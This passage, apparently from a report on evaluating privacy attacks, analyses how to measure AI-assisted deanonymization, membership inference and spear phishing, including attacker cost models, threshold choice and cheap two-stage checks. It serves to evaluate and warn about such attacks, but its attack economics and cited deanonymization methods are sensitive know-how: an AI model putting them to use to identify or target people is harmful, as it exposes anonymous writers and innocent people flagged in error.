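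These duties explain much of medicine's hostility to weak tests. A health service has to see everyone who tests positive, and Hingorani worries that following up false positives would take money from prevention for everyone else. An attacker doesn't owe the people on the list an explanation, a second opinion or treatment. The 80% standard for a good screening test exists partly to protect patients, so an evaluator who used it to declare an AI system safe would be applying it to a system whose user has no such concern.

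Medical researchers can also eventually find out whether they were right. Dibden and colleagues could check cancer and death records decades after women entered their study, whereas a security service that detains someone for secretly belonging to a banned organisation may never find out whether that person was a member.

The comparison is weakest when people change their behaviour in response to the search. Inherited DNA doesn't change because a clinic sequences it, but people who learn that a government is reading their posts can delete old ones, write less or move to private channels. If members of the banned organisation did this well enough to halve the distance between System A's two curves, the number of targets in its first 1,000 names would fall from 28 to about six. The top of the list is very sensitive to such changes because it depends on the few people who stand out most.

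People who miss medical screening differ systematically from those who attend. Attendance in the study by Dibden and colleagues was roughly 70% to 81%, and they note that they had to correct their results because women who don't attend tend to have a higher risk of dying from breast cancer. An attacker doesn't need anyone to attend, but a system that reads posts can't rank people who post nothing. If targets are more likely than others to keep quiet, a test that includes only people with plenty of text will overstate the share of targets the system could find.

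Hiding may not help for long. Anyone who copied the posts before their authors deleted them still has them. Silence can also become a clue if mainly people with something to hide go quiet. A person can conceal only the clues they know about, while a model may rely on turns of phrase that its user couldn't name. An evaluator can investigate how far these effects offset each other by testing the system both on people who wrote freely and on people who were trying not to be found.

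## How privacy research scores attacks that succeed on only some people

Privacy researchers have long studied attacks that work on only some people. System B, which is certain about a tenth of its targets, would score well above System A on their usual measure. They would call such a result a serious breach, although a medical test that found only one case of a disease in ten, with complete certainty, would fail the standard for population screening.

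Much of this research concerns membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person had the disease.

### Why averages hide a successful attack

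Researchers used to test these attacks mostly on equal numbers of members (records from the training data) and non-members, and to report accuracy or the AUC. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, rejected both measures and used two hypothetical attacks to show why. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about anyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but Attack A exposes one person in every 1,000 beyond doubt, while Attack B is practically useless. Attack A's AUC is also close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Carlini and colleagues put it at about 51%, but their description of the attack implies 50.1% at most.

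They also found a real attack with the opposite fault. It guesses that an example was in the training data if the model makes an unusually small error on it. Against a model that sorts photos into ten categories, this attack was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of photos with the smallest errors, where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. It was much better at recognising non-members, with no mistakes among the 1% of photos with the largest errors, but that is little help to someone looking for members.

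Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true positive rate, or recall, at a very low false positive rate such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At 0.1%, the photo attack found no members. Their own attack, which adjusts for each example's difficulty, found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false positive rates.

They also recommended drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary plot, false positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the width, too little to see. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100%, each tenfold step takes up a fifth of the width, so rates from 0.001% to 0.1% take up two fifths.

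Carlini and colleagues preferred these two rates to precision because they don't depend on prevalence, which is often unknown. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues had argued in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) for reporting precision as well, because tests with equal numbers of members and non-members are unrealistic. In their example, the members are patients admitted to hospital during an epidemic, and the non-members are everyone else in the city.

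As the opening example showed, precision is far higher in a balanced test than in a population where targets are rare. An evaluator can report the true-positive and false-positive rates, as Carlini and colleagues advise, and use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at each prevalence an attacker might face.

### The measure in 2026

Five years later, researchers still report recall at low false positive rates, usually beside the AUC. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to strengthen attacks on image classifiers. The method raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88 and, at a false positive rate of 1%, found more than ten times as many members as strong earlier attacks.

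The same improvement can look much larger on one measure than on the other. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a new attack raised the average AUC only from 0.816 to 0.878. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it found 15–40% of members, depending on the kind of text, compared with 3–10% for the earlier attack. At 0.1%, the new attack still found 4–18%.

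Many test sets are too small for such strict thresholds. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) covers a contest on genetic data in which one group of records had 13 members and 103 non-members. A single false alarm in this group is a false positive rate of 0.97%, so the group is too small to measure a rate of 0.1%. With weak privacy protection in place, one attack found 30.77% of members at a false positive rate of up to 1%, and the attack by Carlini and colleagues found none. But the first result is only four people out of 13, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 61%.

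A rule of thumb in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) is that an evaluator needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the four test sets in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) would allow roughly 79, 28, 15 and 5 false positives, so only one clearly meets that minimum. The study reports recall at false positive rates of 1% and 10% instead. This makes its results more stable, but Carlini and colleagues had already dismissed rates of 3% to 40% as too high to matter in practice.

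Retraining an attack can also change which people it finds. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) compared repeated runs of the same attacks. For most attacks, the runs had fewer than 10 correctly identified members in common at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and fewer than 50 at 1%. Counting everyone whom at least one run flagged increased both the number of members found and the number of false alarms. An attack with 5% recall may therefore expose a different 5% of members after retraining, so the members that one run misses aren't necessarily safe.

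Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, doubt that the newer measure is enough. They compared four studies of language models and found that the AUC was still the most common measure. They consider true and false positive rates limited too, but give little evidence against recall at very low false positive rates. Their stronger objection is that researchers often collect non-members after a model's training, so an attack can succeed by detecting differences in date or topic. When one of the four studies drew members and non-members from the same domain, the AUC fell to about 0.5. A stricter threshold can't correct this, because an attack that detects newer text could identify non-members with great confidence without measuring what the model memorised.

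### Finding the person behind an account

Deanonymization is the attempt to find out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account. It requires picking the right person out of thousands, whereas membership inference sorts records into two groups. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) studied how well language models can do this. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it used, such as GPT-5.2.

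In one experiment, researchers gave an AI agent with web access the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) at 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the names it gave were correct. It must therefore have given about 25 wrong names and no name for about 87 users.

Other experiments used a fixed pool of candidates. For each profile, software shortlisted the most similar candidates, and a language model chose among them. One test matched people's profiles on the professional network LinkedIn with their Hacker News accounts. The other two split each user's history on the forum site Reddit in two, by film community or by date, and the task was to match the halves. The older method in the table is statistical, adapted from a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix released.

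| Test | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method, 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit, different film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

Recall at 90% precision is the share of people whom the attack matches correctly when it gives only its most confident answers and 90% of those are right. It shows what a cautious attacker could achieve, which neither F1 nor a median error does. Whether a change to the attack appears to improve it can depend on the precision an evaluator chooses. In the LinkedIn test, allowing the model more reasoning made no real difference to recall at 90% precision (54.2%, compared with 55.0% for less reasoning), but raised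 it from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision.

Results at 99% precision depend on very few errors. Recall of 45.1% means about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, four errors in about 449 answers would be consistent with a true precision from about 97.7% to 99.8%. Another analysis in the same study, with the same pool of 89,000 candidates, gives a recall of only 33.0% at 99% precision. The difference is unexplained, but one or two wrong matches made with high confidence could move the threshold a long way. The older method's 0.1% recall is a single person, so "450 times better" would be a poor summary, although the improvement is certainly large.

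Recall falls slowly as the pool of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. For a million candidates, Lermen and colleagues estimated a recall of about 35% at the same precision by extending a straight line through the results for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates in the Reddit test with a one-year gap. That pool is 100 times larger than any in the test, and they describe the estimate as a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error.

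### Abstention and the choice of people

These results depend on letting the attack abstain, because an attack that has to name someone for every account can't keep only its best answers. In one small test, the agent tried to identify 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice. It named nine correctly and one wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 26. It therefore identified 25% of the users, but 90% of the names it gave were right. An attacker willing to target any of these people would have had only one false lead among ten names.

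Abstention is less useful to an attacker looking for one particular person, because the attack will most likely return no answer for that person. This attacker also can't use methods that require many accounts at once, such as ranking proposed matches against each other, which gave the best results in the Reddit test with a one-year gap.

The choice of people may make recall look higher than it would be in a real attack. To know the right answers, Lermen and colleagues needed Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They then removed the links, but these users had not been trying to hide. A reader raised this in a comment on the researchers' summary of the study, and the researchers accept that such users may share more identifying information than people who really want to stay anonymous.

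The Reddit tests favoured people who had written a lot. For the test with a one-year gap, users needed at least 200 comments over at least three years, with 100 or more in each half. The film test included only people who had mentioned at least one of the same films in both halves. Among them, recall at 90% precision ranged from 3.1% for people with one film in common to 48.1% for people with ten or more. The 14% of users with at least five films in common accounted for about 45% of the correct matches. A single recall figure for all users would therefore depend heavily on the mix of talkative and quiet people in the test.

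Some choices made the tests harder. The one-year gap removed discussion of the same events from the two halves, and the film test used only people's opinions of films. The most realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had redacted before publication. The agent identified nine, or 7%. Lermen and colleagues had to check these answers by hand because there was no answer key, so the figure is less certain than the others. It is also much lower than the 67% for Hacker News users, but the tests differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from people's efforts to hide.

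### When most people have no match

In every fixed-pool test so far, everyone had a match among the candidates. A real attacker may have a list of employees and want to know which of them write on a dissident forum, when almost none do. Lermen and colleagues derived a formula for precision in this situation.

Suppose the attacker looks for matches for M people who have one and N people who don't. The share with a match is π = M / (M + N). Three kinds of answer are possible:

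- The attack finds the right match for some of the M people. Their number is M × recall.
- It gives a wrong match for others among the M people. Their number is M × false match rate.
- It gives a match for some of the N people, which is always wrong. Their number is N × false positive rate.

Precision is the number of right answers divided by the number of all answers. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by M + N gives

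precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + π × false match rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

This is Bayes' rule from the opening example with one extra term, for naming the wrong person when the right one was available. It lets an evaluator measure the three rates once and then calculate precision for any π. For example, an attack might have a recall of 50%, a false match rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its precision would be 91% if everyone has a match, 78% if one person in ten does, and 32% if one in 100 does.

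### Testing a claim about one person in 10,000

Using this formula, Lermen and colleagues report that their attacks still reach a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. They conclude that language models could probably identify a few people even where almost nobody is identifiable. That would matter a great deal for surveillance of whole populations, but the test was far too small to establish their conclusion.

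Suppose an attacker looks for matches for a million people, of whom 100 have one. A recall of 9% gives nine correct matches. At 90% precision, the attacker can wrongly match only one of the 999,900 people without a match, which is a false positive rate of about one in a million. By comparison, Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to n fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* quotes results for fingerprint identification at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

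Lermen and colleagues tested 5,000 people without a match. If the attack had wrongly named one of them, the measured false positive rate would have been one in 5,000, or 200 in a million. Nine right answers and 200 wrong ones give a precision of about 4%. Even if the attack had found all 100 matches, its precision would have been only 33%. The reported 90% precision is therefore possible only if the attack named none of the 5,000 at that threshold.

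With no false positives, the last term of the formula is zero and π cancels out:

precision = recall / (recall + false match rate).

Once the threshold is strict enough to exclude all 5,000 people without a match, the calculation gives the same precision whether one person in 10,000 has a match or one in a billion. Recall therefore had to level off as matches became rarer, though Lermen and colleagues found it surprising that it did so, at about 9%. The levelling off results from the size of the test and doesn't show how the attack would perform on the next million people.

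Finding no errors in a test does not mean the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. They give the rule for samples of more than 30.

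For 5,000 people, the upper bound on the false positive rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, the attacker with a million people to match would get about 600 wrong answers along with the nine right ones, for a precision of about 1.5%. The table shows precision at a recall of 9% for three false positive rates, each compatible with having seen no errors. The table assumes no false matches, which favours the attack.

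| People with a match | No false positives | One in 5,000 | Three in 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 10% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 100% | 82% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 31% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 4.3% | 1.5% |

So the test supports the claim of 90% precision if at least about one person in 18 has a match. If only one in 10,000 does, the test results are consistent with almost any precision from 1.5% upwards. Supporting the claim at that rate would require testing about three million people who have no match and getting no false positives.

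Mansfield and Wayman warn that the rule of three is over-optimistic when trials are not independent, which may be the case here. The 5,000 people were all different, but the attack compared them with the same 10,000 candidates, and a few candidates with very ordinary profiles could attract many of the false matches. A different pool might contain more such candidates.

The study's appendix gives another reason for doubt. Lermen and colleagues sorted 10,000 people, half of whom had a match, by how similar each was to the closest candidate. They report that this ordering "barely surpasses" a random one at separating people with a match from people without. For recall to reach 9% with no false positives, about 450 correctly matched people would have to rank above all 5,000 people without a match. An almost random ordering would practically never produce that result. Either the 9% comes from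 a better confidence score than the one in the appendix, or the ordering is far better at the top than this description suggests.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their estimates have high variance when matches are rare, and that accurate ones would require many expensive reruns. They give this as a reason for not applying the formula to their strongest attack, but the same problem equally affects the weaker attacks behind the 9% figure. Rerunning an attack on the same 5,000 people could average out randomness in the model's answers, but it would not show how the attack performs on the kind of person who turns up once in 100,000.

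The 9% figure also can't be combined with the 35% estimate for a million candidates, because the 35% assumes that everyone has a match and the 9% comes from a pool of only 10,000. An attacker searching a large platform would usually face both a large pool and some targets who have no match in it. A larger pool gives an attack more chances to find a convincing lookalike for someone who isn't there.

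The attack could still do harm. At a precision of 1.5%, the attacker would have to check about 68 names for each correct one, roughly twice as many as with System A's list. Someone with the staff to check 609 names would still uncover nine of the 100 people with a match, whereas picking a person and a candidate at random would almost never uncover any.

This is also the main weakness of measuring danger by recall at a fixed high precision. System B reaches 10% recall at 90% precision, while System A scores practically zero, even though 28 of its first 1,000 names are targets. An evaluator who reports recall only at 90% and 99% precision assumes an attacker who can tolerate very few mistakes. To cover attackers who can check hundreds of names, or who don't care whom they harm, the evaluator also needs to report recall at 10% and 1% precision.

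## What wrong guesses cost the attacker and the people flagged

The lowest precision an attacker can accept depends on how much time or money each wrong guess wastes and how much a right one is worth. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research studied this trade-off in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but dealing with each person who replies takes time, which is wasted if the person backs out before sending money. Most people who read about stolen Nigerian millions recognise the scam and delete the email. Herley argues that this helps the scammer, because the few people who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

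### When a name is worth pursuing

In Herley's model, a population of N people contains a share d of targets, called the prevalence. The attacker makes a net gain G from pursuing a target and loses C from pursuing a non-target. Pursuing someone who has a probability p of being a target therefore brings pG − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive when p is greater than C / (G + C). If G is nine times C, the attacker profits on average from pursuing anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a target.

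For a whole list of flagged people,

expected return = N × [d × recall × G − (1 − d) × false positive rate × C].

A slightly looser threshold adds some targets and some non-targets. If recall rises by Δr and the false positive rate by Δf, the attacker gains N × d × Δr × G and loses N × (1 − d) × Δf × C. Loosening the threshold pays until the two amounts are equal, which happens when

Δr / Δf = ((1 − d) / d) × (C / G).

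The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The curve is steepest at strict thresholds and flattens as the threshold loosens, so an attacker who needs a steep slope has to keep the threshold strict and the list short. The required slope is steeper when targets are rarer or wrong guesses cost the attacker more.

If scores follow two normal curves of equal width, with centres μ standard deviations apart, then

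recall at the best threshold = Φ(μ/2 − ln(slope) / μ).

Herley's main example is a system with an AUC of 0.9, which requires a μ of 1.81. (A figure caption in the paper gives 1.18, apparently a digit swap.) Suppose the gain from one target offsets the loss from nine wasted attempts, and one person in 10 is a target. The best slope is then 1, and the attacker should pursue 81.8% of the targets. If only one person in 100 is a target, the best slope is 11 and the share of targets pursued falls to 34%. The attacker then pursues about 24 times fewer targets, although targets are only 10 times rarer and the AUC is the same.

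The decline gets steeper as targets become rarer. If one person in 100,000 is a target and each target is worth 100 wasted attempts, the best slope is about 1,000 and only 0.19% of targets are worth pursuing. That is about four of the 2,000 targets in a population of 200 million. (Herley gives 80, which doesn't match the paper's own figures for this system.) Herley concludes that some attacks on very rare targets are no economic threat to anyone.

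### What happens when follow-up gets cheaper

Herley's conclusion depends on C, the cost of a wasted attempt. This table varies only the value of a target relative to C. It uses the same system, with an AUC of 0.9, and a population of one million with 1,000 targets.

| G/C | Share of targets worth pursuing | Targets pursued | Non-targets pursued | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 4.5% | 45 | 228 | 17% |
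| 90 | 34% | 337 | About 12,700 | 2.6% |
| 900 | 80% | 802 | About 167,000 | 0.5% |

If follow-up becomes 100 times cheaper (top row to bottom row), the attacker pursues about 18 times as many targets and more than 700 times as many non-targets, and profit rises about 31-fold. Precision falls from 17% to 0.5% because the attacker can now afford to go much further down the list. An evaluator who looked only at precision might think the system had become less dangerous.

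Easier follow-up makes an even bigger difference with a weaker system. With System A, which has an AUC of 0.80, an attacker with a G/C of 9 should pursue only about three of the million people and would usually find no target among them. With a G/C of 900, the attacker should pursue about 694 targets, along with 247,000 other people.

Cheaper follow-up also removes much of the protection that targets get from being rare. The best slope depends on density and cost together, so a hundredfold fall in cost almost exactly cancels a hundredfold fall in density. Targets who are one in 1,000 then become about as exposed as targets who were one in 10 before the fall in cost. Cheaper follow-up would also weaken a defence Herley suggested, which is to add decoys, people who look like targets but yield nothing, to make real targets harder to find.

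The best measurements of falling costs come from spear phishing, in which scammers tailor emails to each recipient. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) compared emails from human experts with emails from an AI tool that researched each recipient online. About 54% of recipients clicked the link in either case. An expert needed about 30 minutes per email, while the tool needed one minute of a person's time and about five cents in other costs. The tool therefore made each attempt about 28 times cheaper if time is valued at the average US wage, or about 13 times cheaper at the average worldwide wage.

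These reductions are smaller than the hundredfold one in the table, but starting from the table's top row, they would still raise the share of targets worth pursuing from 4.5% to 39% at the world wage, or to 56% at the US wage. The 30-minute estimate is rough because it is based on two of the researchers writing four profiles by hand.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that, at US wages, an expert writing these emails would lose about $31 an hour compared with an ordinary job, while someone using the AI tool would make about $66. The estimate assumes that each successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate borrowed from legitimate marketing. It leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, so it probably overstates the profits.

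Other estimates cover even less of the work. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that generating a personalised email costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that plans and carries out an extortion attack for about $0.70 per run, and argues that this would make smaller victims worth attacking. Neither figure includes the cost of collecting money from victims. In *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), Schneier and Raghavan argued that scams had been limited by the slow work of persuading victims, and that chatbots would remove that limit by holding thousands of conversations at once.

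Even if labour were free, a wrong guess could still expose the attacker. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that when malware sends itself to a victim's contacts, any contact who isn't fooled might warn the victim and ruin the whole attack. The spies looking for informants in Syria faced a similar risk. For such attackers, C includes the chance of exposure, which a cheaper model doesn't necessarily reduce. A police force that can detain people openly doesn't face this risk.

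The attacker also has to pay to score everyone, whether or not the system flags them. If scoring one person costs s, scoring N people reduces the expected return by N × s. Carlini and colleagues used a model to search a million web images for sensitive financial information, at about one cent per image. The model flagged 210 images, of which 12 contained such information. A person could look through all 210 fairly quickly, so the 94% error rate among them hardly mattered. But scoring the million images cost about $10,000, or $833 per useful image, which made the search unprofitable at the time.

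They also argue that errors do little to limit attackers in general. They write that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the attack loses only 10% of its value. That is true if failed attempts cost nothing. If each failure costs as much as a success brings in, the attack loses 20%. An attacker using System A's list of 1,000 names, 972 of them non-targets, profits only if a target is worth more than about 35 wasted investigations.

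### What used to hold attackers back

Herley gives several reasons why real attackers would pursue fewer people than the formula implies they should. One is that they might run out of money before finding a target. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and a target is worth $20,000. At the best threshold, the least likely targets still worth pursuing have about a one-in-1,000 chance of being targets. An attacker with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and, at that success rate, has about a 61% chance of finding no targets.

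This exaggerates the risk, because one in 1,000 is the rate for the last people on the list. With an AUC of 0.9, the average rate for the whole list is about one in 410. Someone who picked 500 names from it at random would have about a 30% chance of finding no target, and starting at the top would lower that chance further. An attacker with little money may still prefer a shorter list. If even the last names on the list had to yield a target about once every 20 attempts, the share of targets pursued with this system would fall from 36% to 0.6%.

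Cheaper attempts largely remove this limit. Lermen and colleagues spent up to $4 to deanonymize one profile. At that price, $10,000 pays for 2,500 attempts. Even at the pessimistic success rate of one in 1,000, the chance of finding no one falls to about 8%.

Another of Herley's limits is a shortage of examples. An attacker needs many known targets to train a good classifier, but when targets are rare, the attacker needs a good classifier to find them. The NSA had this problem with its seven known couriers. Language models weaken this limit because they have learned from other text how people write about politics, religion or money. An attacker with no known targets can start from a written description of whom to look for.

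The attacker needs known targets to find out how well the system works. Herley imagines an attacker who believes that the AUC is 0.99, that one person in 1,000 is a target, and that each target is worth 100 wasted attempts, when the true figures are 0.90, one in 10,000, and 20. He calculates that this attacker would gain about 1/6,900 of what they expected.

Even that is too generous, because the calculation assumes the attacker still chooses the best threshold for the true conditions. An attacker who used the threshold that suits their mistaken beliefs would pursue about 9,500 non-targets in a population of a million and find about 30 targets, whose combined value would offset only 600 wasted attempts. Language models don't solve this problem, and an attacker who trusts a model's confident explanations may be even more likely to make this mistake.

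Variety among targets also protects them in Herley's model. Suppose an attacker could profitably pursue 34% of the targets in one large group. If those targets instead fell into 20 smaller groups, each requiring a separate kind of attack, the attacker could profitably pursue only 2% of them, because the targets for each attack would be 20 times rarer.

A general-purpose model can search for many kinds of secret at once. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the emails of each of 150 employees of the energy company Enron and asked it to describe the people each employee was writing to. It correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer could ask a model to look for whatever each person would most want to hide, such as an affair, an illness or a crime. Targets would then be much more common than in a search for one kind of secret. Searching all the Enron emails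 this way would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025, so how much the variety of people's secrets protects them also depends on the price of running the model.

### Checking the list before acting

An attacker can also lose less to wrong guesses by running a quick, inexpensive check on people before spending more time or money on them. In this two-stage search, the system makes a long list and a separate check shortens it. The strength of the check is its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which it confirms targets divided by the rate at which it confirms non-targets. As in disease screening, the odds that a confirmed person is a target are the odds before the check multiplied by this ratio.

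On System A's list, 28 of the 1,000 people are targets, so the odds that someone on it is a target are 28:972. If a check confirms 90% of targets and 1.8% of non-targets, its likelihood ratio is 50, and the odds for the people it confirms are 1,400:972. Precision rises from 2.8% to 59%, and about 25 targets and 17 other people remain on the list.

If a check costs a hundredth as much as a wasted action, 1,000 checks cost as much as 10 wasted actions. Acting on the 17 people wrongly confirmed brings the total cost to about 27 wasted actions, and the attacker finds 25 targets. The attacker breaks even if each target is worth about 1.1 times the cost of a wasted action, compared with 35 times without the check. The check misses three of the 28 targets, a loss most attackers would accept.

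Carlini and colleagues used a similar process to look for security flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions. A model flagged 54 of them at a cost of $270, and the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19. They expected the cost of false positives to approach zero once models could also do the checking.

A model may repeat its mistakes when it checks its own list. In the example, suppose 10% of the non-targets on the list are people such as journalists and academics, who look like members of the banned organisation because they constantly write about it. If the check also relies on their posts, it may confirm all 97 of them. Adding 1.8% of the other non-targets brings the number wrongly confirmed to about 113, and precision falls from 59% to 18%. The check's likelihood ratio on this list is then about 8, although it might be 50 if measured using non-targets chosen at random. An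 evaluator therefore needs to test the check on people the first stage has flagged.

Errors can also carry over when one inference depends on another. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, call this "proxy hopping". In their example, a model uses a phone's motion sensor to infer how someone is moving, then infers an emotion from the movement. If it gets the movement wrong, the second inference starts from a false premise. A check on someone's political views could fail the same way if it depended on a wrong guess about where the person came from.

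Checking whether the evidence is consistent doesn't help if it all concerns the wrong person. The tool that Heiding and colleagues tested produced accurate profiles 88% of the time, and its possible errors included describing someone else with the same name. More research on that other person could add consistent detail without making the profile more accurate. The recipients had also told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which made them easier to identify than strangers would be.

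A better check uses evidence that would be wrong for different reasons. Phone records might distinguish a journalist from a member when posts can't, though the NSA's search suggests that a journalist's calls can mislead too. Independent evidence often costs more, because the attacker has to buy data, send someone to look, or question a person directly.

### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors face a similar trade-off when they decide whom to send for a biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a measure called net benefit:

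net benefit = recall × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × w.

The weight w comes from the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. For example, a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one serious prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at that risk are 1:9, so w is 1/9, which means the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

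Dividing Herley's expected return by N × G gives the same formula, with C/G in place of w. The doctor therefore uses the same cut-off as an attacker for whom a target is worth nine wasted attempts. The formulas match because both compare the value of a correct decision with the loss from a false alarm. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce, who called these quantities "profit" and "loss".

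*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that accuracy is equivalent to net benefit in the special case where w is 1. An evaluator who relies on accuracy therefore assumes that the attacker loses as much from a wasted attempt as they gain from a target. This is why flagging nobody had the highest accuracy in the opening example.

Medical researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients differ in how much they mind a false alarm. They also compare each test with treating everyone and treating no one. A test is useful only at thresholds where it beats both. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies this standard to classifiers that screen for opioid misuse.

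An evaluator can do the same for attackers. This table compares System A with System B, which is certain about 100 targets. The values are net benefit multiplied by the population of one million, so a value of 100 is as good for the attacker as finding 100 targets with no wasted attempts. The attacker uses the best threshold for each system, and pursuing no one always scores zero.

| G/C | Lowest probability worth pursuing | System A | System B | Pursuing everyone |
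| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 10% | 0.1 | 100 | −110,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 33 | 100 | −8,990 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 159 | 100 | −2,330 |
| 900 | 0.11% | 419 | 100 | −110 |

System B is better for the attacker until a target is worth about 200 wasted attempts, and System A is better after that. So as follow-up becomes cheaper, the more dangerous system changes from B, which identifies a few people with certainty, to A, which gives vague information about everyone. If a target were worth more than 999 wasted attempts, the attacker could profit by pursuing the whole population, but a good ranking would still save money.

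The table assumes that the attacker can turn scores into correct probabilities. Vickers and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a hypothetical model that divides every patient's predicted risk by 10. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk of serious cancer would be told it was 4% and might decide against a biopsy. An attacker who relied on scores like these would stop far too early in the ranking.

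Net benefit also treats every target as equally valuable, which doesn't suit an attacker looking for one particular person. It is hard to apply when the gain isn't money, which is why Heiding and colleagues left espionage and sabotage out of their profit estimates. An evaluator can still ask how many wasted investigations a security service would accept for each group member it found, without putting a price on either.

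### Harm that the attacker doesn't pay for

In medicine, the cost of a false alarm includes the pain and risk of a biopsy for a healthy patient. An attacker counts only their own losses. The harm to everyone else requires a different calculation. Herley doesn't write one out, but the same quantities give

total harm = N × [d × recall × harm per target + (1 − d) × false positive rate × harm per non-target].

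The attacker's formula subtracts the cost of pursuing non-targets, while this one adds the harm done to them. As follow-up gets cheaper, pursuing non-targets can therefore cost the attacker almost nothing even as the total harm to them grows. In the earlier example with a G/C of 900, the attacker pursued 802 targets and about 167,000 other people. If each non-target suffered 1% as much harm as a target, their combined harm would still be about twice that of all the targets. Herley makes a similar point about spam, which may cost the people who ignore it far more than spammers earn from those who respond.

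When an attacker punishes everyone flagged, lower precision means more innocent victims. If a government detained everyone on a list of 1,000 names, System A's list would include 972 innocent people. A list from a system that met Hingorani's standard for a good screening test would include about 750, and a random list would include 999. If detention harms everyone equally, all three lists cause the same total harm.

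A system that is no better than chance can therefore do serious harm if officials trust it. Suppose a government that would not have detained anyone without a list detains everyone on the list this system produces. It would detain about 999 innocent people and one member of the organisation. A test that counted only how many more targets the system finds than chance would give the system a score of zero.

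Engelmann and Nissenbaum give reasons to expect such misplaced trust. They argue against "privacy nihilism", the view that protecting particular kinds of data is pointless because AI can infer anything from anything. They say many impressive claims about inference come from researchers who matched easily obtained data to a crude label for something complicated, such as political orientation or depression. A precise accuracy figure then makes the result look scientific, even if nobody can explain why the data should reveal the trait or how accurate the inference needs to be.

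One model predicts whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican from their face with 72% accuracy. Suppose a tool for finding members of a banned party correctly classifies 72% of members and 72% of everyone else, and one person in 100 is a member. Only about 2.5% of the people it flags would be members. An official who had heard that the tool was "72% accurate" might easily think a flagged person was probably a member.

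This argument is a good reason to distrust a score as evidence about a person, but it doesn't show that the score is useless to an attacker. An attacker doesn't need to know why a pattern in someone's photos or posts is associated with belonging to a group. If the pattern holds in the population the attacker is searching, it will put more members near the top of the list. But it may not hold there if the researchers found it in a convenience sample of people who openly stated their views.

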